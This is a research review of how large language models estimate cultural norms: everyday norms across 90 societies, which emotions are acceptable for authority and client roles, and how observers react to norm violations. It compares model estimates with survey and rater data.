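Earlier tests of models on cultural differences mostly concerned broad values or etiquette. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten questions from international values surveys to five GPT models. When the prompt named no country, the answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the three newest models closer to its people's answers in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, had models judge whether characters behaved acceptably in short stories based on etiquette from 75 countries. Even when the prompt stated the relevant rule, the best models were right less than 82 per cent of the time, compared with over 95 per cent for people. The human figure comes from two graduate students.

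*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) measured how much societies differ in their view of the same ordinary act, which neither of the tests above did. It used ratings of identical scenarios from 90 societies, collected in the Global Study of Everyday Norms. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people rated 15 behaviours, such as talking, eating, arguing and kissing, in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a party. The scale ran from −2.5 to 2.5, and the median society had 54 ratings per scenario.

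The samples do not represent whole populations. In the average society, about 70 per cent of respondents were students. Still, the differences between societies in belief in God and two sets of social values were similar to those in nationally representative surveys (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). The survey also included five contexts that describe the actor or the bystanders, such as the actor's gender. The published analysis and the test of language models based on it leave these contexts out, so both compare situations and societies but not roles.

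For that test, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, first had GPT-5 estimate each society's average rating of every scenario. Based on the results, they predicted that models would underestimate the differences between societies, and would identify those differences better for behaviour that people find vulgar. They registered both predictions before testing three newer models, and both held for all three.

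| Model | Compression | Pattern correlation | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Respondents with a larger error, in the average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

On average, the models understated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. GPT-5's pattern correlation of 0.27 means that its estimates account for only about 7 per cent of the variation between societies. Correcting for sampling error in the survey and for variation in the models' own answers raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40, so sampling error is not the main reason they are low.

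Within a single society, however, the same estimates correlate highly with people's ratings across scenarios, because societies largely agree about which acts are more appropriate than others. One worldwide ranking of the 150 scenarios fits every society fairly well, so a model can score highly on Japan without knowing anything specific to Japan. For the same reason, a test in the United States alone cannot show whether a model knows specifically American norms or only norms that nearly everyone shares.

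The models' advantage over individuals also shrank, from beating at least 96 per cent of respondents in the American study to beating 46 to 82 per cent in the average society. This happened even though Eriksson and colleagues again compared the models' estimates with people's own opinions, which favours the models. The models did worse partly because they rated acts as less acceptable than people did and exaggerated the contrast between appropriate and inappropriate acts. Their ratings were spread 33 to 58 per cent more widely across scenarios than the survey averages.

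### How much the estimates add to a world average

The average-answer baseline shows what these figures mean in practice. Suppose we know the true world average for a scenario and give it to every society. If we measure errors in units of the real spread between societies, this baseline has a typical error of 1. A model with compression c and pattern correlation r has a typical error, ignoring any overall shift, of

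√(1 + c² − 2rc)

For a scenario with each model's average figures, this comes to 0.99 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In such a scenario, someone who already knew the world average would gain almost nothing by asking one of these models how a particular society differs from it.

Scaling up GPT-5's estimated differences between societies to their full spread would raise its error to 1.21, because c would equal 1 while r stayed at 0.27. Scaling worked for Model A in the invented example of three countries because that model's pattern correlation was 0.99. The error is smallest when c equals r, so a good forecaster with poor information compresses the differences somewhat, and one with information as poor as GPT-5's should make societies look even more alike than GPT-5 does.

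These calculations describe a scenario with average figures, and the models do much better on some behaviours than on others.

### Where the models do better

GPT-5's pattern correlation, averaged over the ten situations, was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models. At a correlation of 0.62, estimates with the right spread would have an error about a fifth below the baseline, which is a useful improvement.

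The survey had asked respondents what someone who disapproved of an act would mainly object to, for example that it was vulgar or inconsiderate. The more people chose vulgarity for a behaviour, the better the models identified the pattern, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviours. The link remained when Eriksson and colleagues accounted for societies differing more about some scenarios than others, and, for GPT-5, when they removed any one behaviour. However, 15 behaviours are too few to establish that vulgarity is the cause.

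They suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what is vulgar. This would fit the pattern theory's distinction between explicit and implicit norms. A guidebook may warn travellers about kissing in public but is less likely to explain how locals feel about reading a newspaper at a party.

Vulgarity may also be easier to learn because it depends little on the situation. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the behaviour alone explained 91 per cent of the variation in how often people called an act vulgar, but only 40 per cent of the variation in how often they called it inconsiderate. To predict vulgarity, a model that has learned how strict a society is about kissing can apply this to all ten situations, but it needs to know much more about each situation to predict what people find inconsiderate.

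### Development and the West

All four models made smaller errors for more developed societies. After removing each society's overall shift in ratings, Eriksson and colleagues found correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between a model's error and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. This is probably because rich countries produce more of the text that models learn from.

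But the norms of developed societies are also easier to predict, because they tend to be closer to the world average and because people there draw sharper contrasts between appropriate and inappropriate acts. The models exaggerate such contrasts for every society, so their estimates would fit developed societies better even if the models contained no more information about those societies than about others. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both features, a weak link with development remained for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no clear link remained for the other two models. The adjustment is imperfect because development and sharp contrasts are so closely correlated (0.71) that the data cannot fully separate their effects.

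For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues measured how far a society departed from the world average and how much of this departure each model recovered. All four models recovered more in Asia than in the West (44 per cent compared with 29 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro), which is further evidence against the idea that the models capture Western norms best.

Results may differ for moral questions. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others inaccurately, especially in the Middle East. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a model can stereotype people's views on religion and sexual morality and still have little information about how they judge eating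 on a bus.

### What happens when the prompt changes

The main test used English prompts, although the respondents had answered in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. Pattern correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' ratings varied more between societies. This variation increased greatly in Claude Opus 4.6, whose compression value rose from 0.41 to 0.82.

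A larger spread is useful only if the estimates differ between countries in the same way as the survey ratings. To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using each country's own language again roughly doubled the spread of Claude's estimates. But for every point by which a country's rating differed from the four-country average, Claude's estimates moved in the right direction by 0.41 points on average, compared with 0.40 in English, so the extra variation did almost nothing to separate the countries correctly. The language of a question can change how a model uses the rating scale, which can look like a cultural difference when each country gets a different language. In two of the other models, the extra variation matched the survey somewhat better.

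Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so language cannot create a difference between them in the survey or in the models' answers to Arabic prompts. None of the four models recovered the real difference. The prompts for the two countries differed only in the country's name, and changing it did not move the answers in the right direction. The models' slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, where a slope of 1 would mean full recovery.

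Differences between students and ordinary residents seem to explain little of the mismatch, although the survey mostly reached students and the models may have been describing residents in general. In the 54 societies with enough students to compare, the students' averages were nearly identical to those of the whole sample. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its answers changed noticeably, but its pattern correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. It also made little difference when they asked directly how appropriate an act was in the named society, without mentioning survey respondents, or when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.41 and 0.55.

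The researchers also had the models estimate average ratings from about twenty years earlier, when another survey had covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies, and compared these with the models' estimates for the recent survey. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right in 65 per cent of scenarios. The other models got it right in 46 to 52 per cent, worse than the 56 per cent they would have reached by always guessing that norms had become more permissive.

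### When the prompt names no society

Many users never tell a model which society they have in mind. When Eriksson and colleagues left the society out, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, gave ratings closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a questionnaire on cultural values, and most also favoured the United States by default. Seven moved closer to another culture when the prompt named it, but the models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

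In the everyday scenarios, the models' default ratings, given when the prompt named no country, were closer to the ratings they produced for the United States than to actual American ratings. Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their actual ratings were to each model's default, and the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. Researchers who don't name a country therefore can't assume that a model's answers match those of real Americans.

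The values study by Tao and colleagues also shows this gap between a model's default answers and its portrayal of a country. Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers were closer to Finland's than to any other country's, at a distance of 0.20 on a two-dimensional map of values. When the prompt asked it to answer as someone born and living in Finland, the distance grew to 2.43. For Jordan, the same instruction reduced the distance from 4.10 to 0.36. Naming a country makes a model's answers reflect its portrayal of that country, which helps only if the portrayal is more accurate than the default.

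### Missing knowledge, poor elicitation or poor calibration

Eriksson and colleagues give three possible reasons why the models make societies appear too similar. The models may contain little information about the norms of particular societies. The prompts may fail to bring out the information they do contain. Or the models may represent how societies differ but convert those differences into numbers poorly. These reasons can also combine, and the researchers say their data do not distinguish between them.

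Poor calibration, or choosing the wrong numbers, cannot be the whole problem. A model that shrank every difference by the same factor would still have a high pattern correlation. Calibration could lower the correlation only if the model used the scale differently for different societies. The models also do not generally make ratings too similar, since they spread them too widely across scenarios.

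The results for kissing make both calibration and elicitation less convincing as full explanations. GPT-5 identified the pattern fairly well for kissing and hardly at all for talking, although the prompt and the scale were the same for every behaviour. If the wording or the numbers were the main problem, GPT-5 should have done badly on kissing too. Missing knowledge explains the contrast more simply. False beliefs may also contribute to Claude's errors, since its estimates of how societies differ were highly consistent when the researchers repeated the question (a reliability of 0.94) but agreed only weakly with the survey.

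A direct comparison would test this further. Instead of asking for ratings, a researcher could ask in which of two countries people would find an act less appropriate. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a pattern correlation of r means that a model puts a random pair of societies in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 57 to 61 per cent for the four models. Even a model that gave the true averages would reach only about 86 per cent, because of sampling error in the survey averages. If the models scored well above 61 per cent when asked to choose between two countries, that would suggest they contain information that their ratings don't show. A score near 60 per cent would suggest that they lack the information.

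To help isolate calibration, a prompt could include real ratings from several other societies before asking about Algeria. These would show the model how widely societies differ and how people use the scale, but would contain no direct information about Algeria. If its estimates for Algeria then became accurate, calibration was the main problem. If they improved only once the prompt included some Algerian ratings, the model probably lacked knowledge of Algeria.

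Elicitation is harder to rule out because a better prompt may always exist. One simple check is to have the same model answer with and without writing out its reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned before answering, had the two highest pattern correlations, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which did not, had the two lowest. But these models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning helps.

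A stronger check would use a model whose internal activations researchers can read, which was not possible with these four. Researchers could train a simple predictor to estimate norms from the activations for some societies, then test it on others. If the predictor's estimates matched the pattern much better than the model's own answers did, that would mean the model had the knowledge but the prompt did not elicit it. The experiments on lawyers and law professors found a similar gap in one model.

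## Which emotions models accept from judges, defendants, nurses and patients

The survey of 90 societies compared acts and situations, but what people accept also depends on who is involved. Anger after an insult may be forgivable in a patient but unprofessional in a nurse. In *Feeling Rules in Language Models*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make such distinctions. Their benchmark, the Feeling Rules Atlas, covers one role with authority and one without it in each of six institutions, and varies what the person in the role feels.

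The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild introduced the term "feeling rules" in 1979 for shared norms about what people should feel and show in a given situation. In *The Managed Heart* she studied two jobs with opposite rules. Flight attendants have to be "nicer than natural" to make customers feel important, while bill collectors may have to be "nastier than natural" to get a debtor to pay. Someone who switched between these jobs would have to relearn when irritation is appropriate. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), the later version of the theory by Leibo and colleagues, also describes roles as having scripts for showing emotion, dressing and speaking.

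### Writing norms down role by role

An earlier project, *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), tried to record what people expect of each role. It began with 129 settings, such as a restaurant or a bus, and used GPT-3 to suggest 928 roles for them. American crowd workers were then given a setting and a behaviour, and described the circumstances in which people would find the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. This produced about 155,000 norms. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist, and also from a patient who is still checking in. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for the barista on duty.

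These norms don't always follow from simpler ones. Drinking soda is usually fine at work and fine for a waiter, but not for a waiter who is serving. A model that had learned only separate rules for waiters and for working hours would get this case wrong.

NormBank is less useful as a human benchmark. When Ziems and colleagues had other people check a sample, a majority judged only 55 per cent of the situations fully correct. Some of the disagreement arose because checkers did not know a custom, as when one worker wrote that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year and another marked this as unexpected. A benchmark for roles needs several people to judge the same case, so that researchers can measure how much they agree.

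### How the Atlas measures approval

The roles in the Atlas are judge and defendant, police officer and person under questioning, welfare caseworker and applicant, nurse and patient, teacher and student, and manager and frontline worker. In one typical vignette, you are a defendant at a court hearing where people cut you off and treat you dismissively while they listen to others. This makes you moderately angry, and you feel the anger in public. The vignettes don't describe how you act on the feeling, so a model has to judge the anger without knowing whether you frowned or shouted.

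Fan and colleagues wrote events that could happen to anyone present, so a judge can replace the defendant while the event stays the same. This is close to the fifth test of faithfulness, in which only the role changes. The comparison is imperfect because a judge who is interrupted in court has to deal with disorder as well as an insult.

The emotions are anger, shame, fear, sadness, pride, joy and hope, each in five strengths from "slightly" to "extremely". Each emotion is paired only with events that could plausibly cause it, so a loss may cause sadness or fear but never pride. Anger, shame, fear and sadness each have two kinds of event, and pride, joy and hope each have one, which makes 11 combinations. With 12 roles, five strengths and a private and a public version, this gives 1,320 vignettes. Anger and shame had three suitable kinds of event, and the procedure picked two for each role,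 so a judge's anger and a defendant's may have different causes.

The Atlas includes an explicit test and an implicit one. In the explicit test, the model judged what was appropriate for a role without playing that role. It was prompted to act as an analyst of social norms and label the emotion "appropriate", "inappropriate" or "depends", based on typical social judgements in that setting rather than its own ideals.

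In the implicit test, the model completed a sentence about whether most people in that setting would consider the feeling acceptable or unacceptable. Fan and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two words after reading a vignette x:

s(x) = log P(acceptable | x) − log P(unacceptable | x)

The score depends only on the ratio of the probabilities a model gives to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". If these are 0.02 and 0.08, the score is log(0.25), or about −1.39, and "unacceptable" has 80 per cent of the two words' combined probability. "Explicit" and "implicit" here refer to two ways of questioning a model, whereas in the theory by Leibo and colleagues they refer to norms that people can state and norms that they cannot.

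To describe how approval falls as a feeling gets stronger, Fan and colleagues fitted a curve to the five strengths of each emotion in each situation:

P(i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βi))

P(i) is the estimated level of disapproval at strength i, from 1 to 5, and β sets how steeply it rises. The threshold, where disapproval reaches one half, is −α/β. If α were −3 and β were 1.2 for a defendant's anger, disapproval would be 14, 35, 65, 86 and 95 per cent at the five strengths, and the threshold would be 2.5, between "somewhat" and "moderately" angry. If α were −4.2 for a judge, with the same β, disapproval of moderate anger would be 35 per cent instead of 65, and the threshold would be 3.5, giving the judge one more step of latitude. The real explicit curves are cruder because each is fitted to only five labels, scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

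### How far the models disagree

Fan and colleagues tested six models, ran the implicit test on four of them, and had people label 480 of the vignettes. The last three columns of the table compare each model's explicit labels with the label most raters chose.

| Model | "Inappropriate" | "Depends" | Implicit "unacceptable" | Same label as raters | Harsher than raters | More lenient than raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
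| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.1% | 9.8% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 67.1% | 14.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% | 14.2% | – | 61.3% | 10.4% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek | 34.9% | 15.7% | 69.8% | 59.2% | 8.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.2% | 16.8% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5% | 18.6% | – | 53.1% | 5.8% | 41.1% |

Llama rated 62 per cent of the feelings inappropriate and Gemini 25 per cent. These figures are 37 points apart, so at least one model must differ by 18.5 points or more from the share that any given population would reject.

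Models differ in which emotions they accept, and chance variation in their answers explains little of the difference. Each model's standard is fairly stable. When Fan and colleagues reworded the question for a tenth of the vignettes, each model's pattern of disapproval hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.91), and repeated sampling mostly gave the same labels.

Besides strictness, the models differ in how much their disapproval depends on whether the situation is public or private and on how strong the feeling is. Gemini's disapproval reached one half at some strength of feeling in 70 per cent of public situations but only 13 per cent of private ones, so it mostly accepted private feelings. For Claude the figures were 80 and 66 per cent. Llama's disapproval in public situations rose by only 7 points on average from "slightly" to "extremely", which suggests that when it disapproved of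 a feeling, it usually did so at any strength.

The models also differed in which roles and emotions they disapproved of. Fan and colleagues compared the models' judgements of moderate emotions in public, across all combinations of role and emotion. The correlation between two models' judgements averaged 0.56. It was only 0.49 for DeepSeek and Qwen, which were about equally strict overall, and highest, at 0.73, for Claude and Qwen, although one was nearly twice as strict as the other. Each combination contains only one or two vignettes, so some of the mismatch is noise. Still, this is much less agreement than on everyday behaviour in the United States, where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 each explained about nine-tenths of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the sharpest splits concerned judges. The variance between models implies that they divided four to two over whether a judge may feel moderate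 hope, pride or joy in public.

### What five raters can settle

Five graduate students in psychology and the social sciences labelled the 480 vignettes. Fan and colleagues treat these labels as a check that the models' answers are interpretable, not as the truth about any society. The raters also answered a slightly different question from the models. They judged what most people *in that role* would accept, while the models judged typical opinion in the setting. The answers could differ because nurses, for example, may hold one another to a different standard from the one their patients apply.

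The table still allows a rough estimate of how strict the raters were. Gemini called 24.5 per cent of the feelings inappropriate. It was more lenient than the raters on 41.1 per cent of the vignettes and harsher on 5.8 per cent, a difference of about 35 points. Adding that difference to Gemini's 24.5 per cent suggests that the raters called about 60 per cent of the feelings inappropriate. The same calculation for the other five models gives between 56 and 63 per cent. "Depends" answers make the estimate less precise, and the 480 vignettes don't perfectly match the full set, but the six results are close. By this measure, Claude and Llama were about as strict as the raters, and the other four models were much more lenient.

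However, matching the raters' average is the easiest of the five tests. If the raters rejected about 60 per cent of the feelings, a program that called every feeling inappropriate would match them about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did hardly better than that, and three models did worse. Claude did best, but beat that baseline by only about seven percentage points.

The five raters agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), and on 30 per cent of the vignettes fewer than four of them chose the same label. One vignette describes a police officer who is mildly angry at a suspect in public. One rater found this appropriate, two found it inappropriate and two answered "depends", while five of the six models called it inappropriate. Scoring a model as right or wrong makes little sense here. It would be more informative to have many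 officers and members of the public judge the case and ask the model to predict how their answers divide.

### When the two measurements disagree

DeepSeek labelled 35 per cent of the feelings inappropriate, but in the implicit test it gave "unacceptable" an average probability of 70 per cent. When each implicit score was converted to a binary verdict, that verdict differed from DeepSeek's label on 48 per cent of the vignettes, and in nearly all of those it was harsher. The two measurements disagreed on only 17 per cent of the vignettes for Claude and 28 per cent for Llama. When Llama's disagreed in public situations, the label was more often the harsher of the two.

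Fan and colleagues read such gaps as a sign of hidden norms, and suggest that DeepSeek's may come from a tendency to please the user. Researchers do find gaps between what people endorse and how they react automatically. But *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) points out that an attitude is implicit because of the mental process behind an answer, not because of how it is measured. In the Atlas, both prompts are explicit questions about what other people would think. The gap is between answers to two similar questions, and the format is one possible reason for it.

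One possible reason the explicit and implicit results differ is that only the explicit test offers "depends" as an answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that allowing neutral answers can greatly change how well models' stated values match their choices in concrete scenarios. We can use the table to work out the largest effect this could have had on the Atlas results. If Qwen had changed every "depends" to "inappropriate", its explicit figure would have risen from 31 to 48 per cent, above its implicit 43, so the missing option could account for the whole difference in its averages. The same change would bring DeepSeek's explicit figure to only 51 per cent, 19 points below its implicit 70.

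DeepSeek's remaining gap could come from the order of the options. The prompt that Fan and colleagues print puts "acceptable" first, and they report no test with the order reversed. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites evidence that the probabilities a model assigns to options are sensitive to their labels and order, and can differ substantially from the answers the model writes. It averages over both orders to reduce the effect of order. Fan and colleagues ran two other checks, and the gaps remained when they used "appropriate" and "inappropriate" instead and when they subtracted each model's preference for one word in the absence of a vignette.

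Claude's consistency may also come from how its implicit score was measured. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that the earlier Claude 3.5 did not provide token probabilities. Fan and colleagues write that they obtained them from Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4, but their procedure also allows a plain choice between A and B when probabilities are unavailable. If they used that choice for Claude, its implicit score was a second explicit answer, and we would expect the two to agree closely.

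For simulation, it matters more which measurement better predicts people's judgements. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) scored the moral judgements of 20 models both by probability and by direct answer, and compared each score with international survey data. The Atlas audit compares only the models' explicit labels with people's. If the raters did reject about 60 per cent of the feelings, DeepSeek's implicit average of 70 was closer to that figure than its explicit average of 35. Its implicit answers might then simulate people better, although a similar average does not show that DeepSeek and the raters rejected the same feelings.

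### Who may be angry

Sociologists have long argued that powerful people have more freedom to show anger. Fan and colleagues tested whether the models follow this rule with a regression on all 7,920 explicit labels. Being an authority instead of a client lowered disapproval by 0.18 in general and by a further 0.31 for anger, a total of 0.49. Adjustments of +0.24 for fear and +0.19 for sadness cancelled the general reduction. The models therefore gave judges, officers and managers more latitude for anger than they gave defendants, suspects and workers, but about the same latitude for fear and sadness.

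The sizes of these effects are uncertain, though their directions are more trustworthy. Fan and colleagues present the coefficients as changes in probability, but the one for strength, 0.42 per step, would then add up to an impossible 168 percentage points between "slightly" and "extremely". Their fitted curves rise by only 15 to 24 points on average. The regression also combines six models that often disagree, so it can't show whether each of them gives authorities this latitude.

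Disapproval was highest in court, followed by police encounters, welfare offices, hospitals, schools and workplaces. This order seems plausible for formal settings, but many of the events were each written for a single institution, so part of the difference may come from the events rather than the institutions.

The audit gives no results by role, so evidence on whether people excuse anger in authorities has to come from other studies. In *Sentimental Stereotypes*, Tiedens, Ellsworth and Mesquita (2000) had 40 people at a business school read about a setback involving a superior and a subordinate. The participants expected the superior to feel more angry than sad or guilty, and the subordinate to feel more sad and guilty than angry. But people may expect anger from a boss without accepting it. A model trained on text with many angry bosses could learn that their anger is likely and wrongly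 rate it as appropriate.

*Anger at work* (2024) reports four experiments with 3,852 people in the United States. Participants sometimes saw angry workers as powerful, but they considered the anger inappropriate and thought these workers deserved less status than those who showed sadness or no emotion.

In *Angry leaders and coworkers*, Hong, Moon and colleagues (2024) asked 237 American and 161 Japanese employees of the same multinational company to rate how appropriate it is for a man to get angry after someone forgets to bring a contract and loses them a deal. The forgetful person was either his subordinate or a coworker of equal rank. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Japanese employees rated anger at a subordinate as more appropriate than anger at a coworker (4.37 compared with 3.67), while the Americans rated anger at a coworker as more appropriate (4.24 compared with 3.81).

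The Atlas is in English and describes Western institutions, yet the models' extra tolerance for angry authorities resembles the Japanese answers in Hong and colleagues' study more than the American ones. The models could still be right about the West, because that study compared a superior with an equal, while the Atlas compares an authority with a client, and only one of its six institutions is an office. But agreement with sociological theory isn't enough to assume that the models' tolerance is correct. A Western bias in the models wouldn't settle the matter either. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that in earlier studies models' interpretations of emotion were closest to those of Western people, but interpreting a feeling is different from judging who may have it.

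The contract story could be a small test of roles and societies together. A researcher would give a model all four versions, with a superior or a coworker in the United States or Japan, and ask for the average rating in each. Replacing the coworker with a superior should raise the Japanese rating by about 0.7 points and lower the American one by about 0.4. A model that had learned only that anger is more acceptable from people with power would raise both ratings.

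## How models expect people to react when a norm is broken

Someone who gets angry at a colleague for forgetting a contract is reacting to a broken norm. A metanorm is a norm about who should react when somebody breaks a norm, and how. If a man leaves his dog's mess on the pavement, his wife may tell him off and a neighbour may grumble about him to other neighbours, but a stranger will usually walk on, and would seem out of line if they told him off the way his wife does. In the theory by Leibo and colleagues, and in many simulations, sanctions maintain norms, so a simulated community with the wrong metanorms could go wrong even if every agent knew which acts are appropriate.

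### What people do about a broken norm

The term comes from Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), where it more narrowly means the willingness to punish someone who did not enforce a norm. Axelrod simulated a group whose members could cheat and might punish cheating they saw. Successful strategies spread. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, Axelrod found that punishing only the cheats could leave a society in a stable state where almost everyone cheated, but the norm held when players also punished those who let cheats off.

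Real metanorms often require less than this. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) had 22,863 people rate the appropriateness of possible reactions to conduct such as listening to music through headphones at a funeral. On a scale from 0 to 5, doing nothing averaged 2.67 across the countries, an angry remark 2.61, gossip 2.40 and avoiding the person 2.02. Doing nothing came first in 31 countries and the angry remark in the other 26. So a bystander who keeps quiet about a minor breach is often doing what others think is right, and does not deserve the punishment Axelrod's players would impose.

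How people react to a broken norm depends on their relationship to the offender. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (2020), Molho, Tybur and colleagues had 257 Dutch people report violations every day for two weeks. Participants gossiped after 44 per cent of violations and confronted the offender after 35 per cent. They were more likely to confront people they valued, and more likely to gossip about or avoid people they valued less. They confronted offenders much less often when one stranger had wronged another.

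### Testing models on 450 broken norms

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know these patterns. They chose 450 Reddit scenarios from the Social-Chem-101 collection, about 90 for each of five areas of moral concern. All described acts that the collection marked as bad or rude. Each scenario had a male and a female version, made by swapping names and relations, but the offender's gender had no robust effect on people's answers.

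The human benchmark came from 871 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and covers only American society. Each person rated three scenarios, which gives about six raters per scenario, or three per version. With so few raters, the majority view of any single scenario is uncertain.

Raters said how the offender would feel, how observers would feel, and what observers would do and should do. They answered for three kinds of observer: close ties (family and close friends), weak ties (coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends) and strangers. The act stays the same while the observer's relationship to the offender changes, so this is a version of the fifth test of faithfulness. Six models took the same survey without a persona: three closed models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma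 3 12B).

Rai and colleagues offered eight emotions to choose from. They classed shame, guilt and embarrassment as directed at oneself, and anger, contempt and disgust as directed at the offender. The other two were pride and compassion. They counted five of the eight possible actions as sanctions: gossip, verbal confrontation, physical confrontation, informing an authority and staying away. The other three were doing nothing, praising and celebrating.

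The survey also asked about the act itself, and raters found only 78 per cent of the scenarios inappropriate and 73 per cent morally wrong, although Rai and colleagues had selected all of them as violations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the wrongness much as people did, while Claude underestimated it and the open models overestimated it. An open model might predict harsh reactions because it rates the act as more wrong than people do. That explanation doesn't work for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose errors must come from predicting what people do about an act they dislike.

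### James and the borrowed underwear

In one scenario, James wears his friend's and his brother's underwear. Suppose his mother, a coworker and a stranger each find out. The table shows what people and models would predict if this scenario drew the average reactions across all scenarios.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| James | Guilt 22%, shame 19% | Guilt 19–27% and shame 13–17% in closed models; guilt 28–32% and shame 24–28% in open ones |
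| His mother | Confronts him 35%, does nothing 22%; shame or guilt 19% | Too much gossip and verbal confrontation; shame or guilt only 4–11% |
| A coworker | Does nothing 38%, confronts him 12.5% | Too much gossip, by up to 66% in open models; almost no shame or guilt |
| A stranger | Does nothing 60%, confronts him 8%; shame or guilt 9% | A shift towards doing nothing in the closed models and GPT-OSS; almost no shame or guilt |

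People expect James's mother to speak to him and the stranger to leave him alone. The models predict that too many of the observers will act. Four of the six predict inaction more often when the observer is a stranger, so they have learned something about social distance, but Llama and Gemma do not. The true gap for this scenario may be wider than the averages suggest, because borrowing underwear is a fairly mild offence, and people in all 57 countries surveyed rated doing nothing as more appropriate the milder the breach.

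The mother's shame also matters. Relatives can feel implicated in what a family member has done, and Rai and colleagues point out that this leads them to make amends or speak to the person privately. The models mostly leave this out, and the observers they simulate condemn James without feeling responsible for him.

When the question changed from what observers *would* do to what they *should* do, the models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation. People still preferred restraint. They also thought that gossip happens but shouldn't, so the models matched people's view by no longer recommending gossip, but departed from it by recommending something harsher.

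### How the harshness differs between models

The open and closed models both overpredicted condemnation, but in different forms. The open models overpredicted observers' anger by up to 27 per cent and disgust by up to 16 per cent. The closed models overpredicted contempt from weak ties and strangers by up to 18 per cent. People expected about the same compassion from every kind of observer, but most models predicted less as social distance grew. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which predicted more compassion from strangers than from weak ties.

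Rai and colleagues also scored the models on a simpler question, whether an observer would feel any anger, contempt or disgust. Precision is the share of a model's predicted reactions that most raters expected, and recall is the share of the raters' expected reactions that the model predicted. When the observer was a stranger, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had 0.69 and 0.96. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of reactions a model predicted for each one the raters expected, which is 0.91 for Claude and 1.39 for Llama. Llama therefore predicted condemnation from strangers about 39 per cent too often, while Claude predicted it slightly too rarely.

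The usual summary of the two measures hides this difference:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It comes to 0.76 for Claude and 0.80 for Llama, so the model that badly overstates condemnation gets the slightly better score.

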